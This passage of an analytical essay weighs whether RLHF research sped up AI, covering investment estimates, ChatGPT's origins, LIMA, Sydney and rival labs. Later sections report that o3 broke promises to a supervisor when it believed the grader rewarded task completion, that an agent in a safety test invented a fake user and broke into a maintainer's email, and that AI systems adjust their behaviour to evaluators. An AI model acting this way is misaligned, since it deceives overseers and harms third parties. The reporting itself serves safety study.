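Christiano argues that researchers had to build the basic method before they could study its harder problems. They can't observe how a system trained on human judgments fails until one exists, and warnings about speculative failures don't persuade people who have never seen the method work. A working version also shows which problems researchers can drop. In his view, much of the earlier alignment research made sense only if learning from people took an impractical number of judgments, and RLHF showed that a practical number was enough.

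More ambitious methods include debate and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help a person judge the work of a more capable system. Both need a way to learn a reward from expensive judgments, which the RLHF teams had already built. Christiano adds that safety researchers gained practice in turning theory into working systems. He thinks a field that avoided every problem whose solution might make AI useful would be bad at engineering when it mattered.

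He thinks the most compelling argument against his work's importance is that most of the follow-up methods worked poorly on GPT-3 and began to work well only on later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else until larger models arrived, and by then other people might have developed RLHF. This weakens his first argument considerably, because there was less reason to develop the basic method quickly if nobody could yet use it for the harder ones.

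Christiano thinks RLHF research did little harm. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so he would normally expect their accidental contribution to capability to be small too. He also thinks it is unwise to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

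In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He estimated his own effect at a few tenths of a percent of progress between 2017 and 2020. Over those four years, 0.3% is about 4.4 days, which fits his guess that powerful AI will arrive perhaps a few days sooner. His estimate includes his work on early language models as well as RLHF, but excludes his colleagues' work, so it doesn't measure the effect of RLHF itself.

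### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka thought ChatGPT had about the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in capability research, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off an arms race between two of the world's largest companies. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, but Christiano thought supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have produced much the same result.

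Christiano first objected that people make claims like this about too many events. OpenAI's founding, the transformer, Google's early caution and Microsoft's willingness to invest had all influenced spending on AI. If each had as large an effect as Habryka's reasoning implied, their combined effect would far exceed the actual variation in spending.

Habryka replied with a rough budget. He guessed that total AI investment was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year and could vary by about half from year to year. About half of that variation, he thought, depended on which products took off:

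$$\$200\text{–}500\text{ billion} \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = \$50\text{–}125\text{ billion}.$$

ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the part that depends on products. That share is plausible, given that the bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. The bank's analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was happy to accept the $10 billion. He also corrected his own objection, pointing out that the squares of independent effects add up, so 100 events that each move spending up or down by $10 billion produce a typical swing of $\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$ billion dollars, rather than 1,000 billion. Many events can therefore have large effects without their combined effect exceeding the total variation in spending.

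### From dollars to weeks

An extra $10 billion is 5% of $200 billion and 2% of $500 billion. If 2–5% more spending for a year produced 2–5% more progress in that year, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 2.6 weeks sooner. Christiano guessed one to two weeks for an increase of that size, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole sped up powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

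Much of the gap comes from how they weigh investment. Habryka expected a good part of the new investment to go directly to building general AI, so he gave it three to five times the weight of average AI spending. That alone raises the estimate from one to two weeks to three to ten weeks. He then allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously, and for early investment attracting more later.

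The multiplier and the total that the $10 billion is compared with are both guesses. Another participant in the discussion thought Habryka's total was inflated and that the major companies would spend more like $50 billion between them in 2023. The $10 billion is 20% of that, so the same crude rule gives about ten weeks without any multiplier. Counting only the most relevant spending has the same effect as giving it extra weight, so applying the multiplier as well would count the same thing twice.

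| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | Accepts about $10 billion | About $10 billion |
| Weight of that money | No special weight | Three to five times average AI spending |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small | At least half |

The figures in weeks are for ChatGPT. An estimate for RLHF research needs two more numbers:

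$$\text{speed-up from RLHF research} = T \times s \times c.$$

Here $T$ is the number of weeks by which ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward, $s$ is RLHF's share of that effect, and $c$ is the fraction of RLHF's contribution that nobody else would have supplied in time. With Habryka's range, a share of one half and no replacement ($c = 1$), RLHF research brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks. With Christiano's range and two invented numbers, a 10% share for RLHF and half of its contribution replaced by others, the answer is between eight hours and a day and a half. The two estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of about five, but the resulting estimates for RLHF research differ by a factor of at least 40. Most of the disagreement about the research is therefore about $s$ and $c$, which can't be determined from the investment figures.

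### Would a delay only have stored up progress?

Christiano has another reason to think the harm was small. If nobody had developed RLHF for several more years, base models would have kept improving while people underestimated them. Eventually somebody would have made the models useful, and years of built-up abilities would have reached the public all at once. AI researchers call this build-up an overhang. Christiano also expects that holding spending down now makes it grow faster later, and he would rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of a delay, partly because he expects most useful safety work to happen shortly before systems become dangerous.

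An example with invented numbers shows what must be true for the argument to hold. Suppose that annual spending on AI doubles every year after a successful chatbot shows what AI can do, and that the chatbot's release could be delayed by a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |
| One-year delay, spending never catches up | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
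| One-year delay, spending catches up at once | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 |

If spending never catches up, the delay halves total spending over five years. If it catches up immediately, the delay saves almost nothing, and spending quadruples in a single year instead of doubling. Christiano's argument holds only if the real case is close to the last row.

The essay *What just happened?*, whose author joined OpenAI in 2021, criticizes this way of reasoning. It says the simplest assumption is that things take time, so doing them earlier lets people do more later. Safety researchers have used overhang arguments to defend faster work on algorithms, more investment and better public understanding of AI, each time assuming that something else would slow progress later. The essay calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed bottleneck is always whatever safety researchers haven't yet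 decided to speed up.

A chip shortage was the most plausible remaining bottleneck. But many people in AI safety, including Christiano, now take seriously that AI may improve its own software so quickly that it needs few extra chips. If they are right, a shortage won't slow the last and most dangerous stage, and the earlier work only brought that stage closer. The essay's author doesn't expect this to happen, but thinks that people who do can no longer rely on the old argument.

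The overhang argument is more convincing for RLHF itself than for investment in hardware. RLHF takes so little computing power that a company discovering it late could have applied it to a much stronger model almost immediately. As Christiano says, usefulness would then have jumped abruptly. But chip factories and data centres take years to build. If ChatGPT had come out later, much of that construction would probably have started later too, and a good part of the delay would have lasted.

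### Money and attention since 2023

ChatGPT did make other companies more willing to invest in large models. In *Empire of AI*, her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that the head of Google Research had wanted to combine the company's computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders took up the idea only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders had shown little interest in large language models before then. According to Hao, Chinese companies and investors began to fund enormous models enthusiastically only after ChatGPT showed that they could make money.

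AI investment soon far exceeded any sum Habryka and Christiano had discussed. According to figures cited in *What just happened?*, it accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and natural gas. If ChatGPT caused even a modest part of this investment, the $10 billion figure was much too low.

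However, the size of the boom doesn't show how much of it would have happened anyway. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an impact because language models were much better than people realised. He expected people to find this out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. On his view, ChatGPT brought a great deal of spending forward by a few months at most. He would rather ask how much spending was brought forward and by how long, which is a better question than how large the boom became. But ChatGPT's success had already prepared the public for GPT-4, so GPT-4 alone might not have had the same effect.

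RLHF research may also have sped up AI before ChatGPT existed, by giving OpenAI a safety reason to build larger language models. Dario Amodei, who led much of that work, told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with". *What just happened?* suggests that Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI, while his colleague Geoffrey Irving supported it. Christiano says that the main case for harm concerns safety researchers who helped train large language models, rather than RLHF. If plans for RLHF helped to justify those models, RLHF is harder to separate from their training than he suggests. A calculation that starts with ChatGPT's $10 billion leaves out this earlier effect.

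Political attention came with the money. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the American institute. He argues that bringing the surge of interest in AI forward by a week did little harm, and may even have helped, because hardly anybody was doing anything to reduce the risk in a typical week of 2018.

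Habryka feared that ChatGPT would make regulation harder, because Google and Microsoft would now both have a lot to lose. Another commenter expected the opposite, because a startled public would demand rules and large companies might welcome any that their smaller rivals couldn't afford. There is now some evidence for each view. Governments set up institutes and legislators wrote bills, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but that bill has not become law and the companies are still racing.

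Both the race and the attention came largely through ChatGPT, so RLHF's share of the blame for the race should be about the same as its share of the credit for the attention.

### Does RLHF hide problems or expose them?

RLHF trains a model to stop doing things that look bad to its judges. A critic can argue that this leaves bad behavior that looks fine, and gives everyone a false sense of security. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and can also train them with deliberately weak judges and have better judges check the results. The second method produces realistic examples of a model fooling its supervisor. As for the false sense of security, he thinks companies would have found some other superficial fix without RLHF.

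Some problems were still visible in 2023. Casper and colleagues listed models that, after RLHF, still made up facts, revealed private information and followed prompts that users had written to get round their restrictions. They were more worried about errors that judges don't notice. In one experiment they cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. If the judges miss an error, training can reward it. Casper and colleagues called this a fundamental limit, meaning that no form of RLHF can fully overcome it. They also thought it unclear how RLHF affects a model's worst behaviour, even if it improves the average.

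Users can sometimes see flattery for themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT too eager to please. The chatbot flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. This supports Christiano's view that people notice problems, but they noticed this one only because it was obvious, and only after the release.

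A model that has learned to please whoever grades it may be much harder to catch, because it behaves exactly like one that aims to do the right thing as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about its grader.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI used early and late versions of o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents with the preferences swapped. Every copy then took a test in which the model promises a supervisor that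 it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and has to choose between keeping its promise and completing the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68, since $(0.87/0.13) \div (0.09/0.91) \approx 68$. A developer who tested the late version only while it believed that honesty would be rewarded would have thought it fairly honest.

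The researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use in a program. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their behaviour changed much less when the invented documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the later models probably hadn't just become better at absorbing such documents.

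The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check. A bigger limitation for judging RLHF is that this run rewarded o3 for results a program could check, not for answers people preferred, so it doesn't show that RLHF makes models seek reward. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chatbot trained with RLHF might be most alert to its grader in conversation, but they did not test this.

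The result matters more for Christiano's broader plan of training AI on its judges' ratings. He had accepted in 2023 that a model trained with RLHF would probably try to get high ratings, even by harming the people who gave them. The experiment gives researchers a way to measure that risk. It also suggests that more training might not help, because a model caught misbehaving may only learn more about what the grader checks.

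Researchers have now shown that AI systems learn to cheat for reward, at least in milder forms than Christiano had in mind, so he can fairly say they have found the kind of failure he wanted them to be able to study. But in December 2022 he also predicted that researchers could probably demonstrate such cheating if it arose, and that in a typical case this would lead to significant slowdowns. By November 2026 he was still trying to persuade companies to slow down.

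### Christiano's warning in 2026

On 9 November 2026, Christiano gave the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

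Field (2026) writes in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Hinton regard RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". Hinton reasoned that a system that gives answers people like may not be pursuing the goals they intended. Christiano described a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email. In a later lecture, Christiano said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

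None of this contradicts his defence of RLHF, because he never expected the simple version to be enough. But it lowers the value of what RLHF was supposed to lead to. In 2023 he thought the research had moved the field a step closer to solutions he expected to succeed. Patel (2026) summarises a gloomier view in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*: better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves.

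In the same interview, Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself, called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now. He thinks their security is too weak to prevent theft, so a competitor could steal the methods and race ahead just when the companies needed to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also objected to algorithms that spread easily without theft. RLHF was one of these, since OpenAI had published it. But AI systems in 2017 were far from dangerous, so he can consistently defend that work and oppose similar work now.

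His new position also helps show how much a delay of a few weeks might matter. Constantin reports that he expects better security to take months, possibly six to twelve. The 8 to 16 weeks that Habryka estimates for ChatGPT would cover 15% to 62% of that time, while a delay of a few days would make no practical difference. Even the longer delay would have helped only if companies had used it to fix their security, and they have had four years since ChatGPT to do that.

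If RLHF research sped up AI progress by a month or two, it probably did more harm than good, because no safety benefit so far is clearly worth that much time. Better-behaved chatbots and a clearer view of how this kind of training fails probably outweigh a speedup of a few days. The case for RLHF research therefore depends mainly on the harm having been small, since the research has not yet produced the larger benefit Christiano hoped for, a way to control systems much more capable than their judges.

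## What RLHF added to ChatGPT, and whether others would have built it

Habryka and Christiano disagree mainly about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and whether somebody else would soon have developed the method. If ChatGPT would have done nearly as well without RLHF, or if another team was about to develop it, OpenAI's research sped up AI much less than the size of the boom suggests.

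### What OpenAI changed

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, OpenAI's web-searching model. John Schulman told Patel in 2024 that people who ask a question usually want to ask another, so his team decided that the next version should hold a conversation. They built it on GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was on the instruction-following models it sold to developers. When GPT-4 finished training that August, the company largely forgot about chat for a while. Later the team mixed the chat data with the instruction data to combine the strengths of both.

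Schulman thinks the chat format made the labellers' job easier. "Complete this text in a helpful way" is a vague task, but most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave. If he is right, some of the improvement that seems to come from RLHF came from giving labellers a clearer task, which would also have helped people writing supervised examples.

In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed Schulman and three colleagues a few months after the launch. Liam Fedus said they had started from the same language model as InstructGPT, used a similar method and added some conversational data, which turned out to help a lot. Schulman said the models scored nearly the same on standard benchmarks. Jan Leike pointed out that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. He also admitted that OpenAI didn't know why ChatGPT had become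 so popular.

OpenAI hadn't expected ChatGPT to become so popular. Schulman told Manke, a writer at UC Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tested the chatbot and liked it, but nobody raved about it. Fedus recalled that about 10% of an early test group used it every day, according to The Verge (2024). If that was the same group, the best early sign of mass appeal was three or four daily users. Some employees bet on how many users it would attract in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report that Willison (2023) quotes, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

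These accounts are good evidence of what the team changed but weaker evidence of why the public cared. OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal told Heaven the team had used such models for so long that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders. Still, the people who knew RLHF best did not think they had removed the last obstacle to a mass market.

### Why the shares don't add up to 100%

Christiano thought three other factors mattered more than RLHF to ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users, made it easy for anyone to try, and released it when few people realised how good language models had become. Even if he was right about all three, RLHF's contribution may not have been small.

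Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ChatGPT gained 100 million users, and that it would have gained 60 million with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, 5 million with the original GPT-3 as its base model, and 1 million as a paid service for developers instead of a free chat page. These losses of 40%, 95% and 99% add up to 234% because the product needed several things at once.

So we need to compare ChatGPT with the best chatbot OpenAI could have released without RLHF, with the same base model, web page and price, and not just show that the interface mattered more. Nobody released that chatbot, but several systems each resembled it in some way.

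| System | Release | Base model | RLHF | Free chat page | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 2022 | GPT-3.5 | No | No | Used mainly by developers |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | August 2022 | OPT, about the size of GPT-3 | No | Yes, in the US | Brief press coverage, much of it about offensive replies |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Yes | No | Used mainly by developers |
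| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes | A million users in five days |
| Bing chat (Microsoft) | February 2023 | Early GPT-4 | Probably not at first | Yes, after a waiting list | Huge interest, alarming replies |

RLHF alone was clearly not enough to attract wide attention, since text-davinci-003 had it and attracted little when it came out two days before ChatGPT. A free chat page was not enough either, as Meta's BlenderBot 3 showed, though that model was also much weaker than GPT-3.5.

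Comparing the two text-davinci models is the closest thing to a direct test of what RLHF added. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which the RLHF version was only modestly better. However, OpenAI warned in its documentation that it might have trained the two on different data, so RLHF may not explain the whole difference. Text-davinci-002 had also learned partly from highly rated answers and already reflected a good deal of human preference, so the comparison tests the reinforcement learning step but leaves out much of the effect of preference learning as a whole.

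Users' impressions are mixed evidence of how much RLHF helped. One person who had run small Turing tests with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT obviously better at dialogue the day it came out. Another noticed mainly that it remembered more of the conversation, which may have nothing to do with RLHF.

Patel asked Schulman whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, and his answer is perhaps the most useful estimate. He said one round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, because even excellent answers may be beyond what the model can produce, and it can't fit those well. But he thought outsiders could have come pretty close by repeatedly editing the model's own outputs and retraining it on the results, which he called non-trivial and a bit more like reinforcement learning. That supports Christiano's view that a substitute existed, although it would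 have taken more work than collecting good conversations.

### Exam scores and 1,000 good examples

OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average score of 73.7% before and 74.0% after, so RLHF added almost no exam knowledge. It improved GPT-4's score on a test of resisting common misconceptions but made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right.

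The exam result supports the idea that the base model has nearly all the ability. But the testers gave both versions worked examples showing what an answer should look like. Most people who opened ChatGPT in December 2022 had never heard of prompting with examples, so a method that makes the examples unnecessary can be worth a lot commercially even if it adds only 0.3 points to an exam score.

Other figures show how much people care about changes in post-training. By May 2024, the current GPT-4 was about 100 Elo points ahead of the original, and Schulman told Patel that most of the gain came from post-training. A lead of 100 points means winning about

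$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-100/400}} \approx 64\%$$

of direct comparisons. The improvements included better data and more rounds of feedback, so RLHF can claim only part of that lead.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), mostly at Meta, tested whether supervised examples could do the same job. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning or reward model. Their paper, *LIMA*, reports that people found the model's answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of comparisons, and those of GPT-4 in 43%. Adding 30 example conversations raised the share of excellent replies in longer dialogues from about 45% to 76%, which fits Fedus's remark about conversational data.

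LIMA is strong evidence that a capable base model needs surprisingly little training to become a pleasant assistant. It is weaker evidence about what developers could have built in 2022 without RLHF. The researchers already knew what a successful chatbot looked like, and their base model differed from OpenAI's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Many of their examples were also popular answers from websites where people vote, so the training data already partly reflected human preferences.

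LIMA's bigger weakness is its bad replies. It gave a safe answer to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent. That matters little for a research model, but a company with a reputation to lose might not have released it. Habryka had argued that RLHF's advantage was largely in stopping a chatbot from saying things that get it withdrawn. Accounts from ChatGPT's makers partly support this. Agarwal told Heaven that the model's habit of refusing requests came from training on human preferences. The stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" emerged in the same way, because raters liked it.

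### Newer comparisons of supervised and reinforcement learning

Researchers have since compared the two kinds of training in much better controlled experiments, mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a card game in which it had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further supervised training lowered it to 3.4%. On a navigation task with changed directions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while further supervised training lowered it to 1.3%.

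If chatbots work the same way, supervised training would have left ChatGPT good at the conversations in its examples and unreliable elsewhere. But *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the failure in the card game to the training prompts, which always used the same wording. Supervised models trained on varied instructions handled new ones much better. Chu and colleagues also had to start with some supervised training, because without it their model didn't follow the required format well enough for reinforcement learning to work.

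In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) let models try each mathematics or programming problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts was large.

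Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and that after reinforcement learning it solves A in 80% of attempts and B in none. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 40%. But given 200 attempts at each problem, the base model solves B with probability $1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%$, so it will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only A.

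To judge whether training creates new abilities, we should look at the results over 200 attempts. But the single attempt matters far more for ChatGPT's success, since someone who asks for a recipe won't read 200 answers to find the good one. Yue and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with RLHF adding little to what a model can do in principle but a great deal to its commercial value.

Both experiments rewarded correct answers rather than replies that people preferred. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) came closer to ChatGPT's case by testing summarising and instruction following. Models trained with RLHF handled inputs unlike their training data better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and their advantage grew as the inputs became less familiar. Their outputs were also much less varied. The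 models were small, and an AI system replaced human judges in much of the evaluation. Even so, the result on unfamiliar inputs favours Habryka's position, because a public chatbot receives requests its developers didn't anticipate.

### The dispute over Sydney

Microsoft seemed to provide a real test in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. In long conversations the chatbot, codenamed Sydney internally, insulted users, threatened some of them and told a journalist that it loved him. Habryka took this as a sign of what happens when a company uses the next best alternative to RLHF, and he called the result economically unviable.

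His argument depends on how Microsoft trained Sydney, which outsiders had to infer. Microsoft released Sydney less than two and a half months after ChatGPT came out, which was hardly enough time to build a whole RLHF process. A Microsoft manager who described the safety work at length mentioned classifying bad outputs and fine-tuning, but not reinforcement learning. In early March, another manager said an update included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which suggests that some earlier versions had not been trained with RLHF. Microsoft then confirmed that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft the model needed more training.

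All this makes it likely that the first public Sydney had little or no RLHF, but only Microsoft or OpenAI could say how it was trained. Some people suggested at the time that Microsoft had used RLHF but had rewarded an unfortunate personality.

Even if the likely account is true, Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It could search the web, so it read news stories about its own bad behaviour, and users planted text online for it to find. In long exchanges it lost track of who had said what and started continuing the argument instead of answering. Microsoft's first fix was to limit conversations to a few turns. All of these problems can be explained without a lack of RLHF, although RLHF might have made the model more robust to them.

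Christiano thought Microsoft had just done the supervised training badly. He pointed out that Sydney kept repeating itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. Habryka was sceptical and offered to bet that more supervised training without RLHF would leave failures far worse than ChatGPT's. Testing this would have been informative, but Microsoft started using RLHF instead.

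"Economically unviable" was too strong in any case. More than a million people joined the waiting list within two days, and Microsoft kept the chatbot running through weeks of terrible publicity. Much of that interest came from ChatGPT's success two months earlier, so it is not evidence that Sydney would have started a boom by itself. Sydney's release does suggest that a rushed supervised chatbot could be fascinating, popular and embarrassing, and that at least one large company would release it anyway.

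A proper test would train two chatbots from the GPT-3.5 base model with the same labelling budget, one using RLHF and the other using several rounds of supervised training on corrected outputs. People would use them through identical free web pages. Because users persuade their friends, the researchers would need to assign whole cities or countries to each version rather than individuals. OpenAI may still have the old model, but the public has already seen ChatGPT, so a test now could measure how much better the RLHF version is, not how many people it would have astonished in 2022.

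### Who else was close?

By November 2022, two other companies had trained conversational assistants with RLHF. Anthropic described its assistant in April and trained the first version of Claude that year, but kept Claude for research. DeepMind published its work on Sparrow in September but also kept the assistant inside the company. People compared Sparrow's replies and tried to make it break 23 rules, such as one against pretending to be human. They succeeded in 8% of attempts.

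Three companies had nearly the same thing within a year, so OpenAI was not the only one that could have released an RLHF chatbot in 2022. But Claude and Sparrow don't show that anyone would have had one if the safety researchers of 2017 had worked on something else. Habryka objected that Anthropic shouldn't count, because it consisted largely of the same people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was an author of the 2017 paper. The objection also applies to Sparrow, because DeepMind researchers had helped to develop the 2017 method and one of Sparrow's senior authors, Geoffrey Irving, had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI.

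| Team | Work before ChatGPT | Use of human judgments | Link to the 2017 research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Assistant, April 2022 | RLHF | Shared founders and authors |
| DeepMind | Sparrow, September 2022 | RLHF | Helped to develop the method; Irving |
| Google | LaMDA, January 2022 | Ratings used to filter and rank replies | No obvious one |
| University groups in Germany and elsewhere | Translation (2018), summarising (2019) | Reward learned from ratings, then reinforcement learning | Could read the paper |

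LaMDA is more informative. Google's researchers asked people to rate whether replies were sensible, interesting and safe, among other qualities, and trained the model to predict those ratings. LaMDA then wrote several candidate replies, discarded the ones it scored as unsafe and picked the highest-scoring reply from those left. WebGPT's best version worked in much the same way. So a Google team outside the safety community had developed much of RLHF without the reinforcement learning. Schulman told Patel that LaMDA and its predecessor Meena were really good at chat, but more for fun than for practical help such as rewriting code. Google had meanwhile used supervised data to fine-tune another model, FLAN, to follow instructions. By January 2022, the company had most of the ingredients in separate projects.

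University researchers had even combined reinforcement learning with human ratings. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler trained a model on people's ratings of just 800 translations, then used the ratings it predicted as a reward to improve a translation system. A year later, Böhm, Gao and colleagues did something similar for summaries with 2,500 ratings, in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. This was the parallel work that Ziegler and colleagues mentioned in 2019.

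Neither group worked in complete isolation, because the 2017 paper was already public. But learning to translate from feedback was an established topic in its own right, and the basic idea would almost certainly have existed without OpenAI. By November 2022, nobody outside the OpenAI circle had applied it to a very large language model and trained a general assistant. That took a big model, a labelling operation and a lot of patience with an unstable algorithm.

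### Would demand have been enough?

Christiano's team took that step early, before it had much commercial value, but he thinks somebody else would have taken it once it was worth money. He thinks Schulman, for example, would have used RLHF or found something equally good.

Schulman himself, however, traced ChatGPT's method to the safety team's 2017 paper and its later work on summaries when he spoke to Manke. He joined that research at about the time GPT-3 finished training because he saw its potential. His account doesn't show what he would have done had there been no such research to join, but it makes him a poor example of independent invention.

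The experience of Meta's researchers also counts against Christiano. They built a chat model with RLHF in 2023, after ChatGPT had demonstrated the demand and OpenAI had published the method. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) recall in *Llama 2* that many of them at first preferred supervised training, and that reinforcement learning seemed rather obscure to language researchers. They changed their minds when it proved effective and saved time and money. If a well-funded team hesitated even then, a team without the OpenAI papers might have stayed with supervised methods for years.

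Schulman has gone further, saying that a few people with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, according to a summary in TeamDay's *John Schulman*. The summary is second-hand, and the claim assumes knowledge that nobody had at the time. But if the claim is roughly right, companies left an extremely valuable product unbuilt for three or four years, which is hard to reconcile with the view that demand reliably produces a method as soon as it becomes worth having.

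Christiano has a good reply, which is that the most likely world without RLHF is one where cruder methods work about as well. If supervised training was a good substitute, RLHF contributed little to ChatGPT's success. Otherwise, companies trying to sell chatbots would have run into the limits of supervised training and had a strong reason to look for something better. RLHF would have been both essential and undiscovered for long only if those companies were unlucky or unimaginative.

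A simple model gives a sense of the numbers. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, 29 months before ChatGPT, so take that as the start of serious demand. Suppose that in any month there was the same chance of an unconnected team developing RLHF for large language models. If the average wait was $m$ months, the chance that nobody had done it by ChatGPT's release is

$$c = e^{-29/m}.$$

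$c$ is about 0.30 with an average wait of two years and about 0.62 with five. The evidence from LaMDA and the universities favours a shorter wait, while the evidence from Meta favours a longer one. The disagreement about replacement comes to a factor of about two, much less than the gap between the two men's estimates of how much RLHF contributed.

RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT is harder to estimate. Its share could be as high as half only if careful supervised training would have fallen well short. Sydney suggests that it would have, but LIMA and Schulman's estimate do not. Putting the share below a tenth means ignoring that people preferred InstructGPT to its supervised version in about 73% of comparisons, and that supervised models have trouble with bad replies. If the share is between a tenth and a half, the research itself accounts for roughly 3% to 31% of ChatGPT's effect. That brings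 powerful AI forward by at most about five weeks using Habryka's highest estimate for ChatGPT, and by a few hours using Christiano's lowest.

Old research plans from Google, DeepMind and Meta could narrow the range by showing whether anyone there proposed training a large language model on human preferences before reading OpenAI's papers and, if so, whether managers turned the idea down. A proposal from 2019 that a manager rejected as too expensive would support Christiano, because cheaper feedback or better models would probably have revived it. Years of plans without any such proposal would support Habryka.

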